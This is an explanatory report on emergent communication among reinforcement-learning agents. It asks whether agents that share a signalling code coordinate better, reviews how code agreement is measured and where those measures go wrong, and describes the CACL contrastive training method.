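# Shared codes in emergent communication: do agents that signal alike coordinate better?

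## How agents learn to signal, and what it means to share a code

Emergent communication is the study of artificial agents that develop their own signals. Designers give the agents a task and a channel for messages but no vocabulary, so the messages mean nothing at the start of training. Any meaning they acquire comes from the agents' attempts to do the task together. One question in the field is whether a group coordinates better when all its members signal in the same way, or whether they only need to understand one another's signals.

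In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (Lo, Foerster and colleagues, 2023), three simulated robots search a 15-by-15 grid with obstacles for a single goal cell. Each robot sees only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it. At every step, it moves and sends the others a message of four numbers. A robot earns 1 point for reaching the goal and another 5 if all three get there, but loses 0.01 points per step, so a search that lasts the maximum 512 steps cancels most of the reward. A robot that finds the goal therefore has good reason to tell the others where it is.

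Suppose robot A sees the goal and sends one set of four numbers, while robot B would send a quite different set for the same scene. Robot C can still find the goal if it has learned both codes. It is less obvious whether the three would do better, or would have learned faster, if A and B used the same code, and whether a shared code would help a fourth robot from another group.

### The Lewis signalling game

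The simplest version of the problem comes from philosophy. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis tried to explain how signs can have conventional meanings without anyone having agreed on them. One of his examples is the lantern code of the American Revolution, retold in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020). The sexton of a Boston church can see whether the British army is coming by land or by sea. Paul Revere cannot, but he can prepare the defence. The sexton hangs one lantern for land and two for sea, and Revere acts on what he sees.

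In each round of the general game, the sender observes a state of the world and chooses a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Both then get a payoff that depends on the state and the act. In the standard version, each gets 1 if the act is the right one for that state and 0 otherwise. The sender thus follows a rule from states to signals, and the receiver follows a rule from signals to acts. The payoff depends only on how the two rules together match acts to states, not on which signals are used.

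Lewis called a pair of rules that always produces the right act a signalling system. Neither player gains by being the only one to abandon it, and another system would have worked just as well. This fits his general account of convention. On that account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises it, a convention is an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Driving on the right is the standard example.

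Lewis's players were rational and knew a good deal about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later dropped both assumptions and showed that natural selection or trial and error can also produce signalling systems. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes the trial-and-error version with urns, for a game with two states, two messages and two acts. The sender has an urn for each state, and the balls inside stand for messages. The receiver has an urn for each message, and its balls stand for acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. In each round, each player draws a ball from the relevant urn and puts it back. If the act was right, each adds another ball of the same kind to that urn.

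At first the pair succeeds half the time. Suppose the first success comes in state 0, with message 0 and act 0. The sender now has a two-thirds chance of sending message 0 in that state, and the receiver has a two-thirds chance of answering message 0 with act 0. Their overall success rate rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. Further successes build on this chance association, and in a game of this size the pair ends up with a perfect code.

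Larger games offer no such guarantee. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that the expected payoff rises on average as the players learn, but also that they can settle on a flawed code. With three states and three signals, for example, the sender may use one signal for two of the states and the other two signals for the remaining state. The pair then succeeds only two times in three, and neither player can improve the result alone. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) calls a sender and receiver "synchronized" when each is the best available partner for the other as it stands, even if the pair is not optimal. A whole group could agree on a flawed code and still do badly, so agreement and quality need to be checked separately.

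### From one signal to a long task

*A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) points out that many of the field's tasks are extensions of this game. The grid search extends it considerably. Every robot both sends and reads messages, and each observes only part of the full state (the positions of the goal, the obstacles and all three robots). A message sent at one step reaches the other robots at the next, but the reward may come hundreds of steps later, when it is hard to tell which message contributed to it.

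Besides reporting facts, messages also help agents coordinate their actions with one another. Planer and Godfrey-Smith distinguish coordinating an act with a state of the world, as in the lantern code, from coordinating one agent's act with another's. Telling other agents where the goal is belongs to the first kind. Another task used by Lo and colleagues involved the second kind. Four predators that couldn't see each other had to surround a moving prey on all four sides, so each predator's move was right only in combination with the others' moves.

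The agents in these tasks learn by reinforcement learning. An agent tries different choices, and the training procedure makes those that led to reward more likely. The urns are a simple form of this. Current work uses neural networks instead, because there are too many possible combinations of grid view and incoming message to keep a separate urn for each.

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) explains why learning to signal this way is hard. A useful message brings a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly. If the receiver does not, training discourages the sender from sending it again. Sender and receiver therefore have to improve together, and random exploration rarely produces a useful message and the correct interpretation at the same time.

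The designer chooses how many networks to train. Under parameter sharing, there is only one, and each agent runs a copy of it on its own observations. The agents therefore have the same sending rule from the start of training. But Foerster and colleagues also gave each copy its agent's index number, which allowed the copies to behave differently.

Under decentralised training, each agent has its own network and learns from its own experience. The agents exchange messages but not parameters or gradients, the error signals used to adjust a network. Lo and colleagues trained their agents this way. Some methods fall in between. DIAL, from Foerster and colleagues, passed gradients from the receiver back to the sender through the message channel during training. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) remark in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that such a channel effectively turns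 the agents into one large network. It is mainly worth asking whether agents agree on a code when their networks are separate, because copies of one network, with nothing to tell them apart, agree by construction.

Researchers have been combining signalling games with deep networks for about a decade. According to the survey *Emergent Language* by Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), earlier simulations mostly used hand-crafted set-ups and supervised learning, and multi-agent reinforcement learning took over between 2016 and 2018. Foerster and colleagues' work on riddles and simple image tasks dates from the start of that period.

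### Why separate groups end up with different codes

In a game with K states, K signals and one right act for each state, a perfect code gives every state its own signal. The first state can take any of the K signals, the next any of the remaining K − 1, and so on, so there are K! = K × (K − 1) × … × 1 perfect codes. That is 2 codes for two states, 6 for three, 24 for four and 3,628,800 for ten.

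All the signalling systems have the same payoff. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Lewis Signaling Games* explains that if sender and receiver relabel the signals in the same way, the result is another signalling system with the same payoff. A hand-written code is just as arbitrary. In a treasure search in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), one condition gave both agents a fixed rule that assigned four symbols to the four quadrants of an agent's position relative to the treasure. Any of the 24 possible assignments would have carried the same information.

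When agents learn a code for themselves, chance events early in learning decide which one they get. According to *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023), Skyrms described this as symmetry breaking, in which the possible codes start out equal and meaning appears when the players converge on one of them. Two groups that learn separately can therefore settle on different codes. If every perfect code is equally likely, they settle on the same one with probability 1/K!, where K is the number of states. For four states, that is 1 in 24.

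A sender from one group and a receiver from the other will then usually fail. The sender's signal for any given state is equally likely to stand for each of the K states in the receiver's code, so the pair succeeds on average one time in K, no better than if the receiver ignored the message and guessed. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, call such codes "equivalent but mutually incompatible". This rate is a baseline, because networks of the same design may tend towards the same codes, and pairs from separate groups would then succeed more often than chance.

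The same problem arises when messages are made of continuous numbers, although the count no longer applies directly. The robots on the grid send four numbers between 0 and 1. A sender could reorder the numbers, or replace any number x with 1 − x, and a receiver that made the same change would lose nothing. These two operations alone give every code 384 equally good versions (4! orders times 2⁴ choices of which numbers to flip).

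### Reading each other without sharing a code

An agent's code, or protocol, consists of a rule for turning observations into messages and a rule for acting on the messages it receives. Some papers, such as *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, use "protocol" for the sending rule alone. The difference matters because two agents can understand each other perfectly even when their sending rules have nothing in common.

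Imagine two robots that have two signals, 0 and 1, and only need to report whether the goal is north or south.

| What the robot sees | Robot A sends | Robot B sends |
|---|---|---|
| Goal to the north | 0 | 1 |
| Goal to the south | 1 | 0 |

Robot B has learned that a 0 from A means north, while robot A has learned that a 1 from B means north, and each goes the right way every time. The two robots match because the receiver reads the sender's messages correctly, which is all they need to succeed together. However, they do not have a shared code, which requires the members of a group to read one another correctly, all send by the same rule, and all read by the same rule. A and B each have an idiolect, a private way of sending that the partner has learned to read.

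Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment in which two neural networks had to work out which tool suited a fruit. One received the fruit and the other received two tools. Although either network could get either role, the same networks used different codes for the same meanings depending on which one was describing the fruit and which the tools.

A third robot, C, can understand A and B even if they use different codes, as long as it can tell which of them sent each message. In Lo and colleagues' set-up, an agent receives the others' messages joined end to end, so its network can learn a separate rule for reading each sender. If the messages didn't identify their sender, and 0 meant north from A but south from B, C could only guess what a 0 meant. A and B would then have to use the same code for C to understand them both, unless there were enough signals for each to have its own. For example,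 A could use 0 and 1 while B used 2 and 3.

Agents can also share a code to different degrees. Consistency is how similar different agents' messages are for the same observation, and researchers score it with measures such as protocol symmetry, which compares those messages directly. Mutual intelligibility is how often two agents succeed when each reads the other's messages. Researchers need to measure it in both directions, because agent A may read B's messages well while B misreads A's. The robots in the table have perfect mutual intelligibility but no consistency.

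### Three tests, and a word with two meanings

Experimenters can test a trained agent with its training partners, with itself as both sender and receiver, or with agents from a separate training run. The last test is called cross-play. The example with north and south shows how much the results can differ if agents from separate runs are equally likely to use either of the two perfect codes.

| Who plays with whom | A and B have idiolects | A and B share a code |
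|---|---|---|
| Training partners | 100% | 100% |
| An agent with itself | 0% | 100% |
| Cross-play, average over strangers | 50% | 50% |

Robot A fails when paired with itself because it sends 0 for north but has learned from B to read 0 as south. Play with training partners cannot reveal this mismatch. In this toy case, sharing a code also doesn't help robots coordinate with strangers, since they always succeed with a stranger that has the same code and always fail with one that has the opposite code.

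Papers use "self-play" for two of these tests. Bullard and colleagues use it to mean play with training partners, while *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a procedure in which one agent controls both players. The two tests are the same when a single network plays both roles, which is probably why the ambiguity has persisted. With separate networks, the tests can give opposite results, so a self-play score means little unless the reader knows which agents played together.

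Researchers disagree about what agents need to coordinate. Lo and colleagues hold that a shared code makes coordination easier and better, since each agent has only one code to learn and can understand every other member of the group. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) explores a rival view, using a sender and a receiver that act in separate environments. On this view, agents can coordinate without a shared code because the reward depends on what the receiver does, not on whether both attach the same meaning to the signal. Bullard and colleagues consider agents that have never met, and argue that they need signals tied to something both sides can perceive, because convention alone leaves too many equally good codes to choose from.

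## How to measure whether agents share a code

A researcher who tested the two robots with opposite signals for north and south would find perfect communication or none, depending on whether each robot played with its partner or with a copy of itself. Researchers can compare how two agents send signals, compare how they read them, or check whether one agent correctly reads what the other sends. Published measures cover all three, sometimes under the same name, and most of their scores can't be interpreted without a baseline.

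### Comparing continuous messages

To calculate protocol symmetry, Lo and colleagues take what one agent observed during an episode, feed it to every other agent in the group, and compare their messages with the first agent's. They use cosine similarity, which multiplies two messages component by component, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the messages' vector lengths. The result is 1 for messages that point in the same direction, 0 for messages at right angles, and −1 for messages that point in opposite directions.

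Write mᵢ(oⱼ) for the message that agent i sends when it receives agent j's observation. For N agents and T time steps, the score is

symmetry = (1/T) Σₜ (1/N) Σⱼ (1/(N − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos( mᵢ(oⱼ), mⱼ(oⱼ) )

This example has two robots and a single time step. The numbers were chosen to give every message a length of 1, so no division is needed.

| Observation | A's message | B's message | Cosine similarity |
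|---|---|---|---|
| What A sees (the goal) | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| What B sees (a wall) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.80 |

The protocol symmetry for this step is the average, 0.88. With three robots, each step would have six comparisons, because each robot's observation goes to two others.

Agents can easily get a high score without telling each other anything. If they all send (1, 0, 0, 0) whatever they observe, they score a perfect 1.

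Low scores are also hard to define. The numbers in Lo and colleagues' messages all lie between 0 and 1, so the cosine similarity of two messages can never be negative, and unrelated codes average above 0. For example, the messages (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) score 0.5. If two agents choose independently and at random among the six messages with two ones and two zeros, their average similarity is also 0.5. If the components are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two random messages have an average similarity of nearly 0.8. A middling score may therefore be due to chance, and the score expected by chance depends on how a group's messages are distributed.

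Similarity is even more misleading when all the components stay close to 0.5. Suppose robot A sends (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4) for north and (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6) for south, while robot B does the reverse. Their codes are exactly opposite, yet their messages for the same observation have a similarity of 0.96.

Shuffling would deal with most of this. The researcher compares A's message for one observation with B's message for a different, randomly chosen observation, and sees how far the score falls. It would not fall at all in the last example or for the agents that always send one message. Lo and colleagues' table of scores has no such baseline. Even its comparisons between training methods are therefore a little uncertain, since each method may produce a different distribution of messages and so a different chance level.

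The symmetry score has two smaller problems. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it treats (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) as identical, although a receiver could easily tell them apart and act differently on each. Also, some training methods directly push messages towards agreement. Lo and colleagues' own method trains each agent to make its messages resemble those it receives at around the same time. A high symmetry score then shows that this training worked, but it is weaker evidence that the agents needed to agree.

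### Comparing strings of symbols

When messages are strings of discrete symbols, researchers usually compare them by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication*, used it to compare speakers in a game where a speaker describes an object with four attributes and a listener has to reconstruct its attributes. Each agent either always speaks or always listens, so researchers cannot pair an agent with itself and have to compare the messages directly.

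The synchronisation score is one minus the average edit distance between two speakers' messages for the same object, averaged over all pairs of speakers. The formula as printed stays between 0 and 1 only if the distance is divided by message length and each pair counts once. Suppose three speakers describe one object as abcd, abcc and bcda. The first two messages differ by one substitution, a distance of 1/4. The first and third differ by two edits (delete the a at the front, add one at the end), a distance of 2/4. The second and third differ by three edits, a distance of 3/4. The average distance is 0.5, so the synchronisation score is also 0.5. Comparing abcd and bcda position by position would give no matches, which seems too harsh, because both contain bcd.

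Synonyms can lower the synchronisation score even when speakers share a code. Speakers choose their messages with some randomness, and one speaker may have several messages for the same object. Rita and colleagues therefore also measure entropy, the average of −log π(m|v), where π(m|v) is the probability that the speaker sends message m for object v. A speaker that always uses the same message for an object has an entropy of 0, and one that switches evenly between two messages has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose two speakers have identical rules, and each switches evenly between two messages that have no symbols in common. They pick different messages half the time, so they score 0.5 on synchronisation despite having the same code. The synchronisation score alone can't distinguish them from the three speakers above, who really do disagree. But low entropy isn't enough by itself, since a speaker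 that sends one message for everything also has an entropy of 0.

Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, apply edit distance to whole episodes. Two agents forage on a small grid and send one of four symbols at every step, and the language similarity score compares the strings that different agents produce from the same starting position. With only four symbols, two random strings of equal length agree at a quarter of their positions on average if all symbols are equally common. Edit distance finds at least that much agreement, so a similarity of about 0.2 shows no agreement beyond chance. The score is also harder to interpret if the agents move differently after the same start, because they then have different things to report. Protocol symmetry avoids this problem by giving every agent the same recorded observations.

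Neither score can detect that two codes differ only in the names of their symbols. If one speaker uses a, b and c exactly where another uses d, e and f, their synchronisation is 0, the same as if they divided up the world in completely different ways.

### Testing what agents do with messages

Another approach is to look at the agents' behaviour rather than their messages. Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, showed two agents different parts of an image and asked both to pick the right caption for the whole image from ten options. After training, they paired each agent with itself. An agent that does well when paired with itself understands its own messages, which they took as the sign of a shared code.

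The terms used for testing an agent by having it play with itself are confusing. Graesser and colleagues call success on this test "mutual intelligibility", although only one agent is involved, and they use "cross-play" for play with training partners. Lo and colleagues cite the Graesser study as the source of protocol symmetry, but protocol symmetry compares the sending rules of different agents, while this test compares one agent's sending rule with its own reading rule.

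Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues turn the test into a ratio called interchangeability. Their text defines it as an agent's success with other agents divided by its success with itself, but their results only make sense if the ratio is inverted. A value near 1 means that agents understand themselves about as well as they understand their partners. It doesn't show how well they communicate, since a group that fails 90 per cent of the time in both tests also gets a 1.

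An agent paired with a copy of itself can fail for reasons other than the code. In the foraging game, for instance, two agents cannot enter the same cell and must pick up an item at the same moment. Because a copy moves the way the original does, the two might get in each other's way. One safeguard is to measure how much the messages improve the pair's performance. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports this benefit for agents paired with themselves and finds it near zero and sometimes negative. Clumsy movement would hurt the pair with or without messages, so a negative benefit suggests that the messages misled the copy.

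*Successful Misunderstandings* compares how the sender and receiver interpret the same signal. After each round, the experimenters look up which action the sender would have chosen if it had received its own signal. If the receiver took that action, the sender's intent was met. If the receiver took a different action but the pair still earned the reward, the round counts as a successful misunderstanding.

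The different tests can be tried on four imaginary pairs of robots that have to report whether the goal is north or south:

| Pair | Same message for the same sight | Success with partner | Success with itself | Intent met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both send 0 for north and 1 for south, and read them that way | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A and B use 0 and 1 in opposite ways, and each reads the other correctly | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
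| A sends 0 or 1, B sends 2 or 3, and both can read all four | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both always send 0 and always go north | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The robots that use different signals but can read all four pass every behavioural test. They might arise if each robot trained partly with the other and partly with a copy of itself. An agent's success with a copy of itself therefore shows only that its own sending and reading fit together, not that the group has a shared code. The robots that always go north communicate nothing but still get perfect scores for both agreement and intent, so only their success rate reveals the problem.

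Averages can mislead here too. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, pairs of agents had their intent met in 49 per cent of rounds on average, but hardly any pair was close to that figure. In about 40 per cent of the runs the intent was met almost always, and in another 40 per cent almost never, because the agents had settled on either the same reading of the signals or the opposite one. In cases like this, a histogram of individual runs is much more informative than a mean. The baseline also changes with the size of the group. On the paper's separate alignment score, three agents would get 0.68 by chance, whereas pairs that agreed only by chance averaged about 0.5.

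### Decoders and relabelling

A researcher can also train a decoder, a separate program that learns to predict some fact about the world from one agent's messages, and then test it on another agent's messages. If the decoder still predicts that fact well, the two agents encode it in a similar way.

Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, tested whether separately trained teams share a code. In each of their 25 teams, an aerial observer sees which of four sectors contains a goal and sends one of four symbols to a ground vehicle. A decoder fitted on one team's symbols identified the correct sector 53.5 per cent of the time for that team and 27.1 per cent of the time for other teams.

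The four sectors did not come up equally often in the data, so always naming the most common one would have been right 44.5 per cent of the time, rather than 25 per cent. The decoder's 27.1 per cent accuracy on other teams was well below that baseline, and its accuracy on its own team was only modestly above it. Yet the teams themselves succeeded about 98 per cent of the time. The likely explanation is that the symbols also carried other information. Chauhan and Bera found that the symbols tracked the direction in which the vehicle had to steer about as well as they tracked the sector. A decoder tests only for the fact its designer chose, so a poor result may mean that the agents were communicating different information.

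Relabelling corrects for codes that differ only in the names of their symbols. The researcher finds the best match between one team's symbols and another's, translates the sender's symbols, and has the sender play with a receiver from the other team. If the codes were the same apart from names, the translation should restore full success. Chauhan and Bera found that it closed 17 per cent of the gap in success between playing with a training partner and playing with a stranger.

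Even that figure is too high. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a shuffled control, which should have destroyed any real correspondence between the codes, it still recovered 9 per cent of the gap. They suggest this is partly because relabelling moves messages towards symbols that the receiver is more used to. So about half of the apparent success of relabelling may not come from a common structure.

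A more flexible translation, which could use a different matching in each of four contexts, did slightly worse than the single matching. Episodes ended as soon as the vehicle succeeded, so two of the contexts averaged only about nine and two time steps, and their matchings were mostly noise. A failed relabelling is therefore also ambiguous, because the codes may divide the world differently or there may be too little data to find the translation.

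All these tests run from one agent to the other, and the two directions can give different results. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) pairs agents that process images with different networks and measures, among other things, how well the right image can be retrieved from the other agent's tokens. Its main table averages the results from A to B and from B to A, and an appendix gives them separately. The separate results matter because the paper also finds that the agents' common token sequences reflect one agent's way of seeing more than the other's, and that this imbalance grows as the networks become less alike.

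### When "consistent" refers to a single agent

Much of the literature uses "consistent" differently, to mean that similar things get similar messages. This is a property of one sender's code, and it need not be related to whether different senders agree.

The usual measure is topographic similarity. It is the rank correlation, across all pairs of inputs, between how different the two inputs are and how different their messages are. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues say a high value is a sign of a more "compositional and consistent" mapping, where compositional means that messages are built from reusable parts.

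Three codes for four objects show how little this has to do with a shared code.

| Object | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | ac | eg | ac |
| Red square | ad | eh | bc |
| Blue circle | bc | fg | bd |
| Blue square | bd | fh | ad |

In code 1, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. Code 2 does the same with other symbols. Both have a topographic similarity of 1, but a speaker of code 1 and a speaker of code 2 never have a symbol in common, so their synchronisation is 0. Code 3 assigns its messages haphazardly and has a topographic similarity of −0.5. Two speakers of code 3 still have a synchronisation of 1, and a listener who has learned the code will identify every object.

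*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* proposes a less demanding standard, for situations where there are fewer messages than inputs and each message has to cover several. A code is semantically consistent if two inputs with the same message are, on average, more alike than two inputs picked at random. Formally, the average variance of the inputs within each message must be lower than the variance of all inputs:

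E[ Var(X | message) ] < Var(X)

Unlike topographic similarity, this measure places no constraint on inputs with different messages. The stated reason is that the same picture can have several quite different captions, so messages can differ in wording but not in meaning.

The paper's next question is whether agents that solve their task perfectly must have a semantically consistent code. The answer depends on the task. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10, all equally likely, and the sender has only two messages. The variance of the inputs is 16.25. A sensible code uses one message for 1 and 2 and the other for 9 and 10, which leaves a variance of 0.25 within each message. A perverse code puts 1 with 10 and 2 with 9. The variances within its messages are 20.25 and 12.25, which average 16.25, the same as the variance of the inputs, so the perverse code is not semantically consistent.

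In a reconstruction task, the receiver tries to produce a number as close as possible to the original, and its loss is the squared error. Its best answer to a message is the average of the inputs that the message covers. The expected loss is then the average variance within messages, which is 0.25 for the sensible code and 16.25 for the perverse one, so the best code groups similar inputs together. The paper's proof that every optimal code for reconstruction is semantically consistent relies on this fact. It assumes that the receiver can use any reading rule and that the sender has at least one consistent code available.

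In a discrimination task, the receiver gets the message and a line-up of candidates and has to pick out the original. Suppose the line-up is the original and one other number, drawn independently. The receiver can identify the original if the two numbers have different messages, but has to guess if they have the same one. The chance that they have the same message is the sum of the squared probabilities of the messages. This is ½² + ½² = ½ for both codes, so the receiver picks correctly 75 per cent of the time with either.

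In this task, only the number of inputs behind each message matters, not which ones they are. The paper proves that, with a finite set of messages, any sender that uses them all equally often can be part of an optimal pair, so a perverse code can be optimal for a line-up. The paper obtains a similar contrast for a stricter property, which also requires near-identical messages to stand for similar inputs, but its experiments on that property were inconclusive.

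These proofs concern what an optimal code may look like, and trained networks needn't produce codes that extreme. The paper also trained agents on images of coloured shapes, and compared each code with a baseline that kept the number of images per message but assigned the images at random. The baseline is necessary because a sender that uses many messages has few images for each, which in itself lowers the variance within messages. Agents trained on reconstruction had 48 per cent less of this variance than their baseline. Those trained on line-ups of 41 candidates had 18 per cent less, so they grouped similar images to some extent even though the proof didn't require it. They also got 62 per cent of line-ups right, against 32 per cent for the agents trained on reconstruction.

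The result assumes that the other candidates are drawn independently and that distance between inputs is a fair measure of difference in meaning. If both assumptions hold, it is a good reason not to infer from success in a line-up game that messages mean anything a person would recognise. It does not show whether several agents would agree on a code. A whole group could use the perverse code, and two agents with the sensible code could disagree about which of its two messages means which.

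### Checking that receivers use the messages

Agents can send informative messages that nobody uses, even though there is no point in signalling to an agent that ignores the signal. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two conditions for communication. Positive signalling occurs if an agent's messages depend statistically on its observations or actions, and positive listening occurs if some message changes what another agent does.

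Lowe and colleagues had two agents play a simple game in which each chose an action and the pair of actions determined their rewards. The table of rewards changed every round, and both agents could see it. They exchanged messages before acting. The researchers measured signalling with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. It is 0 if the message gives no information about the action and rises as the message becomes a better predictor. Despite its name, the measure does not compare speakers with each other.

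Speaker consistency can be well above chance even when messages can't help anyone. In games with two actions per player, it was 0.20, well above the level for random messages, and one agent seemed to be announcing its moves. But it was also 0.20 when the experimenters trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before it arrived.

The network's design caused this, because the same internal layers produced both the action and the message. In learning to choose actions, these layers had sorted situations by the action each required, and the messages reflected this sorting by accident. Speaker consistency was 0.17 even when the experimenters did not train the message output, and it fell to 0.03 when they used separate networks for actions and messages. The receivers also had little reason to use the messages, because they could predict the other player's action about as well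 from the table of rewards alone.

Lowe and colleagues propose detecting listening with a measure called the causal influence of communication. The researcher freezes a situation, gives the receiver each possible message in turn, and records how the probabilities of its actions change. The researcher then averages the mutual information between message and action over many situations. In 89 per cent of the two-action games, the influence was within 2 per cent of its minimum. The minimum in the paper's tables is the logarithm of the number of messages (1.386 with four messages) rather than 0.

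Holding the situation fixed matters because pooling situations can hide a link between messages and actions. An older measure, instantaneous coordination, looks for a link between one agent's messages and the other's actions across all situations together. Suppose a sender always announces its move truthfully, and the receiver always gives the best reply. If the best reply to the same announcement is one action in half of the situations and the other action in the rest, the pooled data show no link, even though the receiver listens every time.

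Switching off the channel can be a misleading test, because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs. Success may drop when the messages are replaced with zeros only because the receiver was never trained on zeros. Comparing agents trained with and without a channel avoids this problem. Lowe and colleagues regard a higher reward with the channel as sufficient evidence of communication, but Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a channel also adds capacity to the network, which could help the agents learn even if they never use it to communicate.

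A comparison with silence is more convincing when it shows that a message moves the receiver towards the right answer. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, a token from the training partner raised the probability that the receiver assigned to the partner's true state from 0.33 under silence to 0.80. The figure under silence might be low because silence is an unfamiliar input, but that can't explain why the token leads the receiver to the correct state.

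Positive listening is an easy criterion to meet, as *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) notes. An agent that reacts to one signal out of ten and ignores the rest meets the definition. The paper adds a stricter criterion based on a degree of sensitivity. An agent is "sensitively listening" when that degree equals the smaller of the number of observations and the number of signals. In a group, a researcher would have to run such a test on every pair, because an agent may follow one partner's messages closely and disregard another's.

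## The view that a shared code makes coordination easier and better

Lo and colleagues make the most explicit case for a shared code. They argue that if all agents send similar messages for the same observations, "agents only need to learn one protocol for the whole group" and any agent can understand any other.

The saving would grow with the size of the group. If five cars at a junction each use their own code, every car has to learn to read four others, which makes 20 reader-sender pairs. Ten cars would make 90. With a shared code, each car has to learn only one code, however many cars there are.

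Lo and colleagues start from the premise that a speaker and a listener need a common understanding of the symbols. This requires only matching, which agents with idiolects can also achieve. They hypothesize that agents do even better if they also signal alike. To support this, they developed a training method that makes the agents' messages more similar and compared it with methods that do not.

### Messages that describe what an agent sees

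The method builds on an earlier one that does not push agents to agree. Reward alone rarely teaches separate agents to signal, so Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, used other means to determine what the agents say and used reward to train how they respond.

Each of their agents has an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first compresses features of the agent's view into a short message and the second reconstructs the features from that message. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction. A message that allows a good reconstruction must contain much of what the agent saw, so it is worth sending. The other agents don't get the second network, so they have to learn from experience how to act on the message.

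Lin and colleagues state that "agents need not use the same symbols to mean the same things". Even so, the method worked much better than training messages by reward. They tested it on three tasks with ten random seeds (independent training runs):

| Task | No communication | Messages trained by reward | Autoencoded messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a partner what a photo shows (reward) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
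| Open a red door before a blue one (reward) | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| All three agents reach a goal (steps, fewer is better) | 169 | 185 | 104 |

The last task is the grid search from the start of this report, with a wider view of 7 by 7 cells. Agents with reward-trained messages took slightly longer than agents with no channel, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

Lin and colleagues also tried to improve the autoencoded messages by training a further network on top of them with reward. The agents did worse on the first two tasks and about the same on the grid search. The researchers suspect that the noisy reward signal interfered with learning how to act.

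These agents may still have ended up with similar codes, because they all had the same network design and reconstruction task and saw the same kinds of scene. Lin and colleagues list the shared design and task as a limitation, since agents in real applications may differ.

### Training agents to send similar messages

Lo and colleagues call their method Communication Alignment Contrastive Learning, or CACL. Contrastive learning, a technique from image recognition, trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of one picture, such as two crops, and dissimilar representations to different pictures. CACL treats a moment in the game as the picture and each agent's observation as a crop. The agents' messages at that moment are then partial descriptions of the same state, and training makes them resemble one another.

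The method counts two messages as a positive pair if they belong to the same trajectory (the record of one episode) and were sent within a window of five time steps. They can come from different agents or from the same agent at neighbouring steps. Negative pairs combine messages from different trajectories. Moments a few steps apart usually have much in common, whereas separate episodes have different goals and obstacles.

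For the messages in one trajectory, the loss is

L_CACL = Σₘ (−1/|H(m)|) Σₕ log [ exp(m·h/η) / Σₖ exp(m·k/η) ]

Here m is a message, H(m) is the set of its positives, |H(m)| is their number, and h is each positive in turn. The index k runs over every message in the batch except m. Each message is scaled to length 1, so the product m·h is the cosine similarity of m and h. The temperature η, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. When m is much more similar to its positive than to anything else in the batch, the fraction is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0.

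Suppose the batch holds only one positive and one negative besides m, with similarities to m of 0.9 and 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the fraction is e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁵) = 0.98, and the loss is 0.02. If the negative were as similar to m as the positive, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. At a temperature of 1, the loss in the first case would be 0.51. A low temperature therefore lets training concentrate on negatives nearly as close to m as the positives.

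Two details of the formula affect how to interpret the results. First, the sum over k also includes messages from the same episode that fall outside the window, so training pushes apart messages from distant moments of one episode as well as messages from different episodes. Second, agents cannot reduce the loss by all sending the same message, because each fraction would then be one divided by the number of messages in the sum, which is a poor score. A constant message would give perfect protocol symmetry, but CACL trains agents away from it.

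Each agent computes the loss from the messages it has sent and received, and adjusts only its own network, so training stays decentralised. The full loss for an agent is

L = L_RL + κ L_CACL

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and κ, set to 0.5, is the weight of the contrastive part. Reward trains the policy, which chooses actions and responds to incoming messages. It does not train the message head, the part of the network that produces messages. An agent never earns anything for sending a helpful message. The messages turn out to be useful only if whatever distinguishes one situation from another is also worth knowing.

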